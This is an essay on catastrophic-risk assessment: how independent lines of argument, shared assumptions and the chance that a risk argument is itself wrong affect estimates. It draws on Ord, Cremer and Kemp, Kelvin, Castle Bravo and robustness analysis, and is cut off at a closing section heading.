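# Independent Lines of Argument in Catastrophic-Risk Assessment

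## What a risk argument is, and the complaint that too many share one form

Catastrophic-risk assessment is the attempt to judge how likely it is that some event will kill much or all of humanity. Nobody can do this by counting past cases alone, because human extinction has never happened and catastrophes just short of it have been rare. An assessor has to argue for a figure, perhaps from geology, the workings of a machine, or expert opinion. Roughly speaking, two such arguments are independent if a mistake that invalidates one would not invalidate the other. Having two arguments gives an assessor some protection against error, unless both depend on the same hidden assumption.

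Forrest Landry, a writer on technology and its dangers, thinks that nearly all published risk assessments assume the same argument form. He makes this complaint in a short note in *Bias in Evaluating AGI X-Risks*, a forum series adapted from his essay on the psychological biases that distort judgements of extinction risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence; an x-risk is an existential risk.) The note begins with how repetition makes a belief seem more plausible. Landry then argues that the literature has become a fragile monoculture, because anything that undermines the shared form undermines far too many assessments at once. He wants a greater variety of argument forms, and especially of background assumptions.

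Landry asserts this without a survey and does not say which form he has in mind. He also opens with "insofar as", which leaves open whether the premise is true. Researchers who later reviewed 67 published estimates found a range of methods, which is evidence against "nearly all", although different methods can still share background assumptions. His factual claim is therefore a guess. The conditional claim, that arguments with a common weak point can fail together, is more interesting, and judging it requires a few distinctions that the note blurs.

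### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the plainest of the three terms: the chance that the human species dies out.

Global catastrophic risk is broader and less clearly defined. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* finds no precise definition, only a general use of the term for events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and perhaps threaten civilisation. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research centres on such risks in Oxford and Cambridge, observe in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that most definitions are based on a large loss of life, such as a tenth of humanity, and that most include the Black Death.

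The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002. In 2013 he defined it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include extinction, a collapse from which nobody ever recovers, and a permanent dystopia in which billions of people stay alive.

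Philosophers have not settled what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys the rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether to judge a catastrophe by the prospects at the time or by what actually happens later. Suppose a war leaves a few thousand survivors with little hope of recovery, but their descendants rebuild everything. The war destroyed most of humanity's expected future if we judge by the survivors' prospects the next day, but the loss was much smaller if we judge by the eventual recovery.

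A second argument for a claim has to be about the same claim. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at 1 in 6, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report this figure as the chance of extinction. If another researcher used a different method and put the chance of extinction at 1 in 6, the two estimates would disagree even though the numbers match, because Ord's also covers collapse and dystopia.

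### Premises, reasons and routes

A line of argument is the set of assumptions, evidence and reasoning that supports a claim about a risk; safety engineers call it a leg. Its form is its structure apart from its subject matter, such as a chain of steps, an extrapolation from past frequency or an appeal to expert judgement. A context assumption is a background condition without which the premises may fail, and people seldom write it down. For example, Cremer and Kemp mention in a footnote that the usual low figures for extinction from natural hazards assume that humanity is exactly as vulnerable today as it was in the Palaeolithic.

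In an invented example, an engineer claims that an old earth dam above a town has a 2% chance of failing through overflow in the next fifty years. She estimates a 10% chance that a storm larger than the builders planned for arrives in that time. If it does, debris has a 40% chance of blocking the spillway, the channel that carries excess water past the dam. If both happen, the overflow has a 50% chance of cutting through the dam before the water drops. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02.

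Her premises are linked, meaning they support the conclusion only together. Neither a great storm nor a blocked spillway does harm without the other. If a colleague shows that the dam's face would resist any overflow, the 50% becomes zero and so does the 2%, however good the rainfall records are. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about AI systems that seek power also has linked premises.

Two more engineers examine the same claim. One looks up the record of similar dams, without analysing storms or spillways. Inspectors followed 1,000 of these dams for fifty years, and 20 of them, or 2%, failed through overflow. The other engineer studies layers of sediment in the valley to estimate how often floods too large for the dam have occurred, and she also arrives at a figure near 2%. These reasons are convergent, meaning that each supports the claim to some extent on its own. If the rain gauge turns out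 to have been faulty for decades, the evidence from the 1,000 dams is unaffected.

A list of routes to catastrophe is different, because any one route is enough, though on the page it can also appear as three numbered items under one heading. The dam could fail because water overflows it, because water seeps through it and carries soil away from inside, or because an earthquake cracks it. Suppose each route has a 2% chance of causing failure in fifty years, independently of the others. The dam survives only if it escapes all three, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.941, so the chance of failure is about 5.9%. Adding the three chances gives 6%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two routes occur together. If the routes depend on one another, the total can be anywhere from 2%, if all three always occur together, to 6%, if no two ever do.

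The three engineers who all studied overflow found no additional routes to failure. The estimated chance of failure through overflow is still 2%, but their work affects how much the town should trust that estimate. It could also have changed the estimate itself. If the sediment had pointed to 5%, someone would have had to reconcile that with the 2%. But it would be wrong to combine three findings about one flood as if they were three separate dangers and report a risk of 5.9%.

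The opposite mistake is to treat a long list of routes as a well-supported case. Suppose the overflow estimate proves worthless, and the only evidence found to replace it gives good grounds for thinking that the dam cannot overflow. The figures for seepage and earthquakes can't support the overflow estimate, because they measure different risks. The total drops from 5.9% to just under 4%, and it can drop much further if those two figures are as badly founded as the first.

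Routes can also share assumptions, and Landry's worry starts to apply when they do. All three dam estimates might assume that the builders followed the drawings. If the builders saved money on clay, the dam is weaker against overflow, seepage and earthquakes, and all three estimates are wrong for the same reason. The 5.9% relied on storms, seepage and earthquakes being independent of one another, but that does not make the errors in estimating their risks independent.

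None of this requires the three estimates to have the same form, and the example suggests that Landry puts slightly too much weight on variety of form. If a deductively valid argument has true premises, its conclusion is true, so a critic can attack only the premises. Extrapolation from past frequency is more vulnerable because it works only while the future resembles the past in the respects that matter. But two extrapolations need not fail together. If an engineer extrapolates from old dams and an epidemiologist from old plagues, a badly kept register of dams doesn't affect the epidemiologist's estimate. Both estimates would be unreliable if technology were changing so fast that the past had become a poor guide to dams and diseases, because they share an assumption about context. Landry does ask for variety in "context considerations and assumptions", and this seems the stronger half of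 his request.

### The techno-utopian approach

*Democratising Risk*, which is linked under Landry's note as an account of the monoculture, describes a different kind of monoculture.

Cremer and Kemp argue that a single cluster of ideas has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's first papers. They call it the techno-utopian approach and say it has three pillars. The first, transhumanism, is the view that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human, with far longer lives, greater intelligence and a greater capacity for pleasure. Under the second, total utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when, so creating additional happy people counts in an act's favour. The third, strong longtermism, is the view that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the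 best effect on the far future.

Together, the pillars produce enormous numbers. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across the stars might run 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives, and he concluded that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, which individual authors accept to varying degrees, and they say that being unrepresentative does not make it wrong. They object to relying on one unusual outlook when nobody knows which outlook is right. As evidence that it is unusual, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

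They use citation counts as evidence that Bostrom's framework is dominant. By May 2021, his 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and it is, because the rival paper dated only from 2018 and some researchers presumably cite Bostrom to disagree with him. This is still more evidence than Landry offers. But citation counts measure whose definitions researchers use, and two researchers can share a definition while arguing in quite different ways.

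Cremer and Kemp's main charge is that the definitions carry moral and empirical assumptions that readers do not notice. The moral assumptions are easiest to see in Bostrom's list of the forms an existential catastrophe can take. One form is failure to reach technological maturity, which he defines as the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technical progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war next year, which many people would find odd. Ord avoids this result by leaving "potential" undefined. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and only then decide what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. They prefer Bostrom's version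 in one respect, because readers who dislike his values can see them.

A definition of this kind can change a risk estimate even when people agree on the facts. Two forecasters might agree that there is a 3% chance of extinction this century and a 10% chance of a comfortable but permanent technological standstill. One follows Bostrom and counts both outcomes, reporting a 13% existential risk, while the other reports 3% because they consider the standstill acceptable.

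The empirical assumptions bear more directly on whether arguments fail together. Cremer and Kemp find that the approach tends to treat technological progress as nearly unstoppable. Analysts then study hazards one at a time (the engineered pathogen, the misaligned machine) and give less attention to how exposed and vulnerable societies are, or to the politics that produces the hazards. Climate scientists and disaster-risk specialists study all of these together. Hazards with a seemingly complete story about how everyone dies get priority over hazards with better data, and Cremer and Kemp think this is why artificial intelligence so often ranks above climate change. They challenge the inevitability of technology by citing the 1976 convention that banned the military use of weather modification and seems to have curtailed further research. One treaty about one technique is weak evidence about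 technologies that promise far more money and power. Still, they have identified a real context assumption, because every estimate that takes a technology's arrival for granted would have to change if governments proved able to stop it.

Cremer and Kemp recommend that scholars separate the science of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of both, state their assumptions, borrow methods from neighbouring fields, bring in people who think differently and submit policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. Their position has not softened in the book-chapter version. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) holds that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system".

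### The replies

Readers soon replied in the comments on Cremer's post about the paper's reception, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). EA is effective altruism, a movement that includes many of the field's researchers and funders.

One commenter there thought the paper was poorly argued because it attempted too much. In several places, the commenter wrote, Cremer and Kemp assert that there is a case against the approach and cite a source or two, without considering what its defenders would say. The commenter gave a good example. Many in the field favour speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, and Cremer and Kemp say only that it is "unclear" why this should be more feasible than outright bans, although defenders of the policy have reasons that the paper could have examined. The same commenter asked how future generations are supposed to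 take part in a democratic process, which the paper does not address. Another reader replied that Cremer and Kemp had not set out to refute the approach. They used it to show how values get into risk analysis, and the harm of having a single approach does not depend on that approach being false. This seems right, but it defends only part of the paper, because a claim that bans would work as well still needs its own argument.

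Others doubted that concern about extinction depends much on the three pillars. One reader imagined somebody with no interest in posthumans who wants eight billion ordinary people to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who values future generations at 1% of the present one. With lifespans of 80 years, that makes 1,250 generations, or ten trillion people. At 1% each, they count for as much as 100 billion people alive today, more than twelve times the present population. Such a person would make many of the same practical choices as a techno-utopian. If so, concern about extinction has several moral foundations, and rejecting any of the pillars would not remove it. Cremer and Kemp agree that very different theories of value give reasons to worry about extinction, but deny that those theories therefore recommend the same policies or support strong longtermism. The remaining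 disagreement is mostly about collapse, stagnation and dystopia, and about what people may do to prevent them.

Another defence appeals to specialisation. It holds that every moral outlook does best by its own standards if its adherents concentrate on what they care about most, so there is nothing wrong with longtermists clustering in a small field about the long term. But the field's recommendations affect everyone. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a protection against catastrophic inventions, and many of the people under surveillance would not share his outlook. *Remarks about longtermism* responds to a related attack by the philosopher Phil Torres, arguing that critics confuse longtermism with one technological-utopian strand of it, which some early proponents did overemphasise. This reply has less force against Cremer and Kemp, who explicitly target that strand.

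Cremer's post also suggests how a monoculture might maintain itself. She reports that some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders, though she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was warranted. Several people with a say over grants replied to the post that such criticism would not count against anyone, and some offered to pay for more of it. Their replies are reassuring about those funders, but even a groundless fear can keep a paper from being published, and a reader who counts the published arguments on each side cannot tell how many were withheld.

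### Values, people and logical form

Cremer and Kemp complain about values and who holds them, while Landry complains about the structure of arguments. A field could fix either problem without fixing the other. A panel of assessors from every continent, with a dozen religions and moral theories among them, might all estimate the danger of pandemics by extending the same table of historical death tolls. Cremer and Kemp would have less to object to, but one error in the table would mislead the whole panel. Five total utilitarians who work together at Oxford might instead divide the problem, with one studying the table, another modeling how a virus spreads, a third investigating laboratory accidents, and the remaining two trying to prove the others wrong. Landry should be fairly satisfied with this group, even though all five want the same future.

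Cremer and Kemp would expect the corridor to do worse than it looks. They cite work by Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse one even when its members are individually less accurate. This helps with arguments only if people who differ in background also differ in how they reason about the question at hand. Sometimes they will. The five utilitarians might all assume that nobody can halt a technology, and a newcomer from disaster planning might be the first to ask why. But the truth of utilitarianism has no bearing on the chance that a particular virus kills everyone, so a sixth assessor with different morals and the same table adds nothing to that estimate.

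## The chance that a risk argument is itself wrong

An assessor who reports a one in a billion chance of catastrophe has reached that figure through an argument that might be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the figure is therefore a conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Anyone deciding what to do about the risk also has to consider the case in which the argument is unsound.

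Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then, by the ordinary rules of probability:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at one in a thousand. The possibility that the report is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Further research would lower the total if it made a mistake less likely, but would hardly change it by reducing the reported figure to one in a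 trillion.

The correction matters much less for moderate risks. With the same two guesses, the chance that the earth dam fails through overflow changes only from 2% to 1.998%.

### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues support their one in a thousand estimate with error rates from medicine. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In hospitals, studies found errors in a median of roughly 5% of drug administrations. Between 15% and 40% of those errors concerned the dose, so about 1–2% of doses were wrong. Ord and colleagues expect risk assessors to be better at arithmetic than hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude, and they think a one in a thousand chance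 of a mistake per simple calculation is reasonable.

The retraction rate and the medical error rate are both imperfect estimates of P(not-A). Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound because a badly flawed paper can go unretracted for decades. Medical errors, such as misreading a chart, differ in kind from errors in a physics argument, such as dropping a factor of two. Small chances of error also accumulate. An argument with 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. The medical figures are enough to show that P(not-A) is far above one in a billion, but not whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20.

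### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about its inputs. Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it leaves out plain mistakes and failures of the underlying science. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. When astronomers estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, their theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity, both of which apply to far more than asteroids. Their model applies the theory to this case by specifying positions, velocities and masses, and by deciding what to leave out, such as the pull of other planets. The calculations turn the model into a probability.

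The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but it is adequate for many purposes. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C given T and M)

A calculation error caused NASA to lose the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. A contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. Such errors can also go unnoticed for years, as a bug in a standard Java search routine did for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

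Ord and colleagues illustrate model error with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers estimated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to a model that neglected the reactions of lithium-7, the more common form of lithium. According to their source, the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected lithium-7 to be almost inert, but fast neutrons split it and released tritium, a potent fusion fuel.

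This explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, give lithium-7 only a minor part in the yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. A second set of codes guards against a bug in the first, but not against an error in data that both use. The lithium-7 explanation was easy to believe because the known rate at which fast neutrons produce tritium from lithium-7 rose more than sixfold within months of the test, and it spread through popular histories and Los Alamos's own documents. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but few records survive and they think the real reason may never be fully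 understood.

Castle Bravo is a striking case of experts being badly wrong when they had every reason to be careful, but it is a weaker example of model error because nobody can now say with confidence which part of the prediction failed.

The rest of the test series is more informative than the anecdote. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists the designers' original predicted yield ranges for five of the devices they exploded. Four of the five yields fell outside their ranges. Three were too high, and the fourth was too low, at 110 kilotons against a lower limit of about 330. Five related designs are a small sample, and the ranges have no stated level of confidence. Even so, the failure rate was far above one in a thousand, which suggests that P(not-A) should be much larger for predictions about a new technology than for the average medical paper.

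The example of a theory error also needs correcting. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin treated the Earth as a hot solid ball that was slowly cooling, and calculated its age from how quickly the temperature rises with depth. He first estimated between 24 million and 400 million years, and later settled on about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within and which nobody had yet discovered. But *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) explains that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes his result. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only about the outermost 100 kilometres of a solid Earth, and most of the radioactive heat arises deeper down.

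Kelvin's main mistake was to assume that heat moves through the Earth's interior by conduction alone. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry objected, calculating that if a churning fluid lay beneath a solid lid 50 kilometres thick, the measured temperatures would be consistent with an age of up to two or three billion years. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, also considers this the primary error. By Ord and colleagues' definitions it looks like a failure of the model, because Kelvin applied sound physics of heat to an incorrect description of the Earth's interior.

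Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age is a better example of theory failure. He thought gravity was the only plausible source of the Sun's energy and that it could have kept the Sun shining for no more than 100 million years. Physicists did not yet know about nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun.

### Are calculation errors independent of the rest?

Ord and colleagues accept that a model's adequacy depends on the theory behind it. But they simplify their formula by treating calculation errors as independent of both, because a calculation can be correct whether or not its assumptions are adequate. That is true, but it doesn't imply that the errors are statistically independent. A team in a hurry is likely to make mistakes in both its assumptions and its calculations. Ord and colleagues also warn that modelers who want a particular answer tend to reach it. The same wish can stop them from rechecking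 a calculation when they like the result.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all teams are careful and have a 1% chance of a model error and a separate, independent 1% chance of a calculation error. The other half are careless and have a 19% chance of each, also independently. Averaged over all teams, each kind of error has a 10% chance. If the two were independent overall, 81% of arguments would avoid both, but the true share is 81.8%. Treating the errors as independent therefore barely affects P(A), and here it is cautious because it slightly underestimates P(A).

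The dependence between errors matters more once somebody finds a mistake. A calculation error is evidence that the team was careless, and in this example it raises the chance of a model error from 10% to about 18%. The rest of the argument therefore deserves less trust than before, even after the arithmetic is fixed. The two kinds of error can also be negatively related, for instance when a more realistic model needs a far longer program with more places for a bug.

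### Which way the correction goes

The formula gives a weighted average of two risks, so the result always lies between them. It raised a tiny estimate in the first example, but it can also lower a high one. Suppose somebody argues that a catastrophe is 95% likely, the argument has a 30% chance of being unsound, and the risk if it is unsound is 10%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.695, or 69.5%.

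Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong tends to make very high and very low risk estimates less extreme, but it doesn't necessarily move them towards 50%. If an argument gives a risk of 10% but has a 30% chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 2% if it were, the overall risk falls to 7.6%. Someone who distrusts the argument may therefore have good reason to worry less.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a hidden mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported. They agree that it could in general, but reply that there is almost no room below one in a billion, so if the argument failed, practically any value the risk could take would be higher. The blogger Scott Alexander (2010) makes the same point with an election in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. In his example, a forecasting model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999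 in a billion chance of winning, and nobody has any other information. Distrust of the model should move the estimate back towards 50%, which is what anyone would say without the model, even though the true chance could be even greater if the model has a bug.

Alexander also gives a case where the possibility of error doesn't raise a small probability. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob has a one in a billion chance of winning, even if we might have misunderstood the lottery. The draw might be rigged, but there's no more reason to think that somebody rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. One in a billion is the starting estimate, so it doesn't depend on a clever argument. But when an argument lowers a risk estimate from a much higher starting point, the chance that the argument is wrong limits the reduction. Alexander notes that an argument we trust 99% can reduce the estimate by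 at most a factor of a hundred, because the old estimate still applies if the argument is wrong.

A second objection is that the method makes certainty impossible. Every argument might be flawed, including any argument brought in to check the first. Ord and colleagues concede this, but reply that a second argument, independent of the first, shrinks the chance that nothing sound is left. They reason this way about safety arguments for particle colliders. Their reply asks for more than it needs, however. The chance that both arguments fail is:

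P(not-A₁ and not-A₂) = P(not-A₁) × P(not-A₂ given not-A₁)

The chance that both arguments fail is lower than the chance that the first fails, as long as the second has some chance of holding when the first fails. The second need not be fully independent of the first. If the first argument has a 10% chance of failing, and the second fails in 60% of those cases, the chance that both fail is 6%. That is below 10%, though independence might have given a lower figure.

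Kelvin estimated the ages of both the Earth and the Sun. The estimates agreed, which probably strengthened his confidence, and both were far too low. Both calculations assumed that there was no undiscovered source of energy, but that error invalidated only the Sun calculation. The Earth calculation failed because it assumed a rigid interior. Two arguments can therefore both be wrong even when the error that invalidates one would not invalidate the other.

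The method also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept reported figures as they stand. The reported risk of one in a billion then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. Even a reader who mostly rejects their method therefore ends up with an estimate about a hundred times the reported one.

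### The risk that remains if the argument fails

All of these results depend on P(X given not-A), which is the weakest part of the method. Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what value to give it in the collider case. In the first example, a guess of one in ten instead of one in a thousand would have raised the result from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

If the argument is wrong, the obvious fallback is the probability one would assign without it. That probability is hard to choose even in the election example. Alexander adds in a footnote that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time, so the fallback could be 50% or 90%, depending on which elections count as similar. For a catastrophe that has never happened, possible fallbacks can differ by many orders of magnitude.

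It also matters how the argument fails, and here the division into theory, model and calculation can help. Imagine a safety argument with a 1% chance of failing. In nine-tenths of those cases the fault is a minor slip in the arithmetic, and the risk is still only one in a million. In the other tenth the theory is wrong, hazards that it excluded are possible again, and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall P(X given not-A) is then about one in a thousand, and theory failure accounts for almost all of it despite being the rarer fault. An assessor with limited time should probably worry less about misprints and more about which dangers only the theory rules out. (Not every slip in arithmetic is minor, as NASA discovered with its orbiter.)

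Another group's estimate can sometimes serve as the fallback, the risk to assume if an argument is wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Price (2023), recalls the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. An outsider who treated the managers' aim as an estimate, gave their reasoning only a 10% chance of being wrong, and used the engineers' figure for that case would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. The engineers could also have been wrong, as could whoever checked them. This regress is less of a problem than it seems, because a modest chance of error usually changes a figure like 1 in 100 proportionally much less than it changes 1 in 100,000.

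When no fallback is available, an assessor can ask how low P(X given not-A) would have to be for the risk to be tolerable. If people will tolerate a one in a million risk, and the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, P(X given not-A) must be below one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider and concluded that such a low figure needed its own argument. The tolerable risk depends on the stakes. As Price puts it, a more disastrous failure has to be more improbable before anyone can safely ignore it.

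Critics have worried that this standard would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that a dropped pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. This reply is much less reassuring when there is a plausible mechanism and only one theory gives us reason to think it won't operate.

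## What makes two arguments independent

Two engineers who examine the same dam can be independent in at least four ways. Their arguments may share no premises. Their results may be related only because both depend on the dam's actual condition. A fault in one argument may make a fault in the other no more likely. Or the engineers may be different people, with different training and data. Each kind of independence can hold while the other three fail, but it is easy to establish one and then reason as if one had established another.

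### Four kinds of independence

Separate premises are the easiest part of independence to check, because an assessor can write out both arguments and compare them. But two arguments with no premises in common can still fail for the same reason. Suppose one engineer writes two reports on a dam, the first about rainfall and the spillway and the second about the strength of the clay. The reports share no premises, but she wrote both in a rush, which makes errors in both more likely.

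Conditional independence is a matter of probability. Let H mean that the dam is weak, and let E₁ and E₂ be two results that suggest it is. The results are conditionally independent if

P(E₁ and E₂ given H) = P(E₁ given H) × P(E₂ given H)

and the same equation holds given not-H. Two good tests for weakness will usually agree, and the condition allows this. It only requires that the state of the dam account for all of the agreement, so that somebody who already knew the state of the dam could learn nothing about one result from the other.

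Suppose two engineers trained together, work in the same office and read separate pressure gauges. They convert their readings into pressures with the same printed table, and a misprint in it makes both pressures wrong by 1%. Each engineer reports only whether the pressure is above a danger level, and the error is never large enough to change that report. If the gauges' errors are independent, the reports are conditionally independent, even though the engineers share a premise, a background and a mistake.

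Two arguments fail independently if learning that one contains a fault doesn't change the chance that the other does. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, invent a murder case that shows why this may not be enough for two arguments to support a conclusion more strongly together than alone. A detective has a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla, and finds a blond hair and some type A blood that must both be the murderer's. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait. Each clue alone therefore raises the chance that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance to about 33%.

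Neither test went wrong, and an error about the blood would not have made an error about the hair more likely. If the same technician ran both tests, the clues share an origin as well as the premise that they came from the murderer, and only their failures are independent.

Two firms in different countries, whose staff have never met and who use no common data, may both assume that a century-old dam has finished settling, since that is a natural assumption for an engineer. If it's false, both firms' arguments fail, probably in the same direction, despite their separate origins.

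Conditional independence is the kind that lets an assessor multiply the Bayes factors of two results to get the Bayes factor for the pair. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Stegenga and Menon prove that two conditionally independent results, if each supports a hypothesis, always support it more strongly together than either does alone. The other three kinds of independence are useful mainly as evidence about whether conditional independence holds.

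Some shared premises are harmless by this standard. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, but physicists are so sure of wave optics that nobody needs to worry about it causing both to fail. But Stegenga and Menon admit that experimenters can seldom tell whether the equations hold. Whether they hold also depends on the hypothesis, so an assessor who finds two methods independent for one hypothesis can't assume they are independent for another.

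### Robustness analysis

Scientists call a result robust if they can reach it by several different means, and the search for such results is called robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins made the idea famous in 1966. Anyone who models a complex system has to simplify it, and may not be able to tell whether a result comes from the important parts of the model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that shared one biological assumption but simplified in different ways. If they all gave similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One result that holds across such models is the Volterra principle, that a poison that kills both predators and prey tends to leave more prey and fewer predators.

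*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) gives the idea a simple mathematical justification. Errors accumulate along a chain of steps, so an argument with three steps, each with an independent 10% chance of error, fails about 27% of the time. But if m separate arguments support one conclusion, each with an independent chance p of failure, they all fail with probability pᵐ. With p at 10%, three separate arguments all fail 0.1% of the time.

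The figure of one in a thousand is valid only if the failures are independent, and Wimsatt gave an example where they weren't. Group selection is the idea that a trait can spread because groups that have it do better than groups that lack it. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them implied that it would rarely matter. But when Wade tested it on flour beetles, he found that selection between groups could overwhelm selection between individuals under a wide range of conditions.

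When Wimsatt returned to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although biologists had known since Darwin that differences in reproduction matter more. The modelers included both sympathisers and sceptics, so their different opinions about the conclusion had not stopped them from making the same assumptions. He thinks they all shared the habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals.

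In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that Levins's models could not be independent, because he required them to share a biological assumption. They also called agreement among models a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. If we knew that at least one of the models was true, any result that followed from all of them would also be true. But usually we know that every model is false in some respect. *Robustness Analysis*, a reply to Orzack and Sober, argues that the method can identify robust theorems, and that these have some confirmation even without direct evidence. The reply may be right about the theorems, but agreement among the models still can't support an assumption they all share.

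Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks the emphasis on independence is a mistake. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He first suspected that the unusual size and shape of this pollen explained the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. A vital force in living matter could also have explained it, but powdered minerals moved as well. These experiments were so alike that if one had turned out to be misleading, the others would have become suspect. Together they were still good evidence, because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Einstein's explanation, that invisible molecules were knocking the grains about, was among those that survived.

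For Schupbach, a new method counts as different from earlier ones when it can rule out a rival explanation of their result. The favoured hypothesis should strongly explain why the new method gives the same result, while some rival not yet ruled out would strongly explain a different one. An assessor can apply this test to a risk argument without estimating any correlations, by asking what besides a high risk could explain why the first argument indicated one, and whether the second argument would have come out differently if that were the explanation.

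This also explains a case from Stegenga and Menon. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could change one type of bacterium into another. They used chemical analysis, two kinds of enzyme test, ultraviolet absorption, movement in an electric field and molecular weight. But they applied all six to samples purified in the same way. Critics replied that the samples could contain up to 5% protein undetected, and that this protein might be causing the change. The six methods came from different parts of physics and chemistry, but they had not ruled out the most important rival explanation. Avery and his colleagues were still right about DNA, which shows that a shared weak point doesn't make a conclusion false.

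Schupbach's test is limited because somebody has to think of the rival explanations. Nobody could have designed a group-selection model to exclude an assumption that no modeler had noticed. Arguments with independent premises or origins give at least some protection against errors that nobody has identified yet.

### How much a shared assumption limits the evidence

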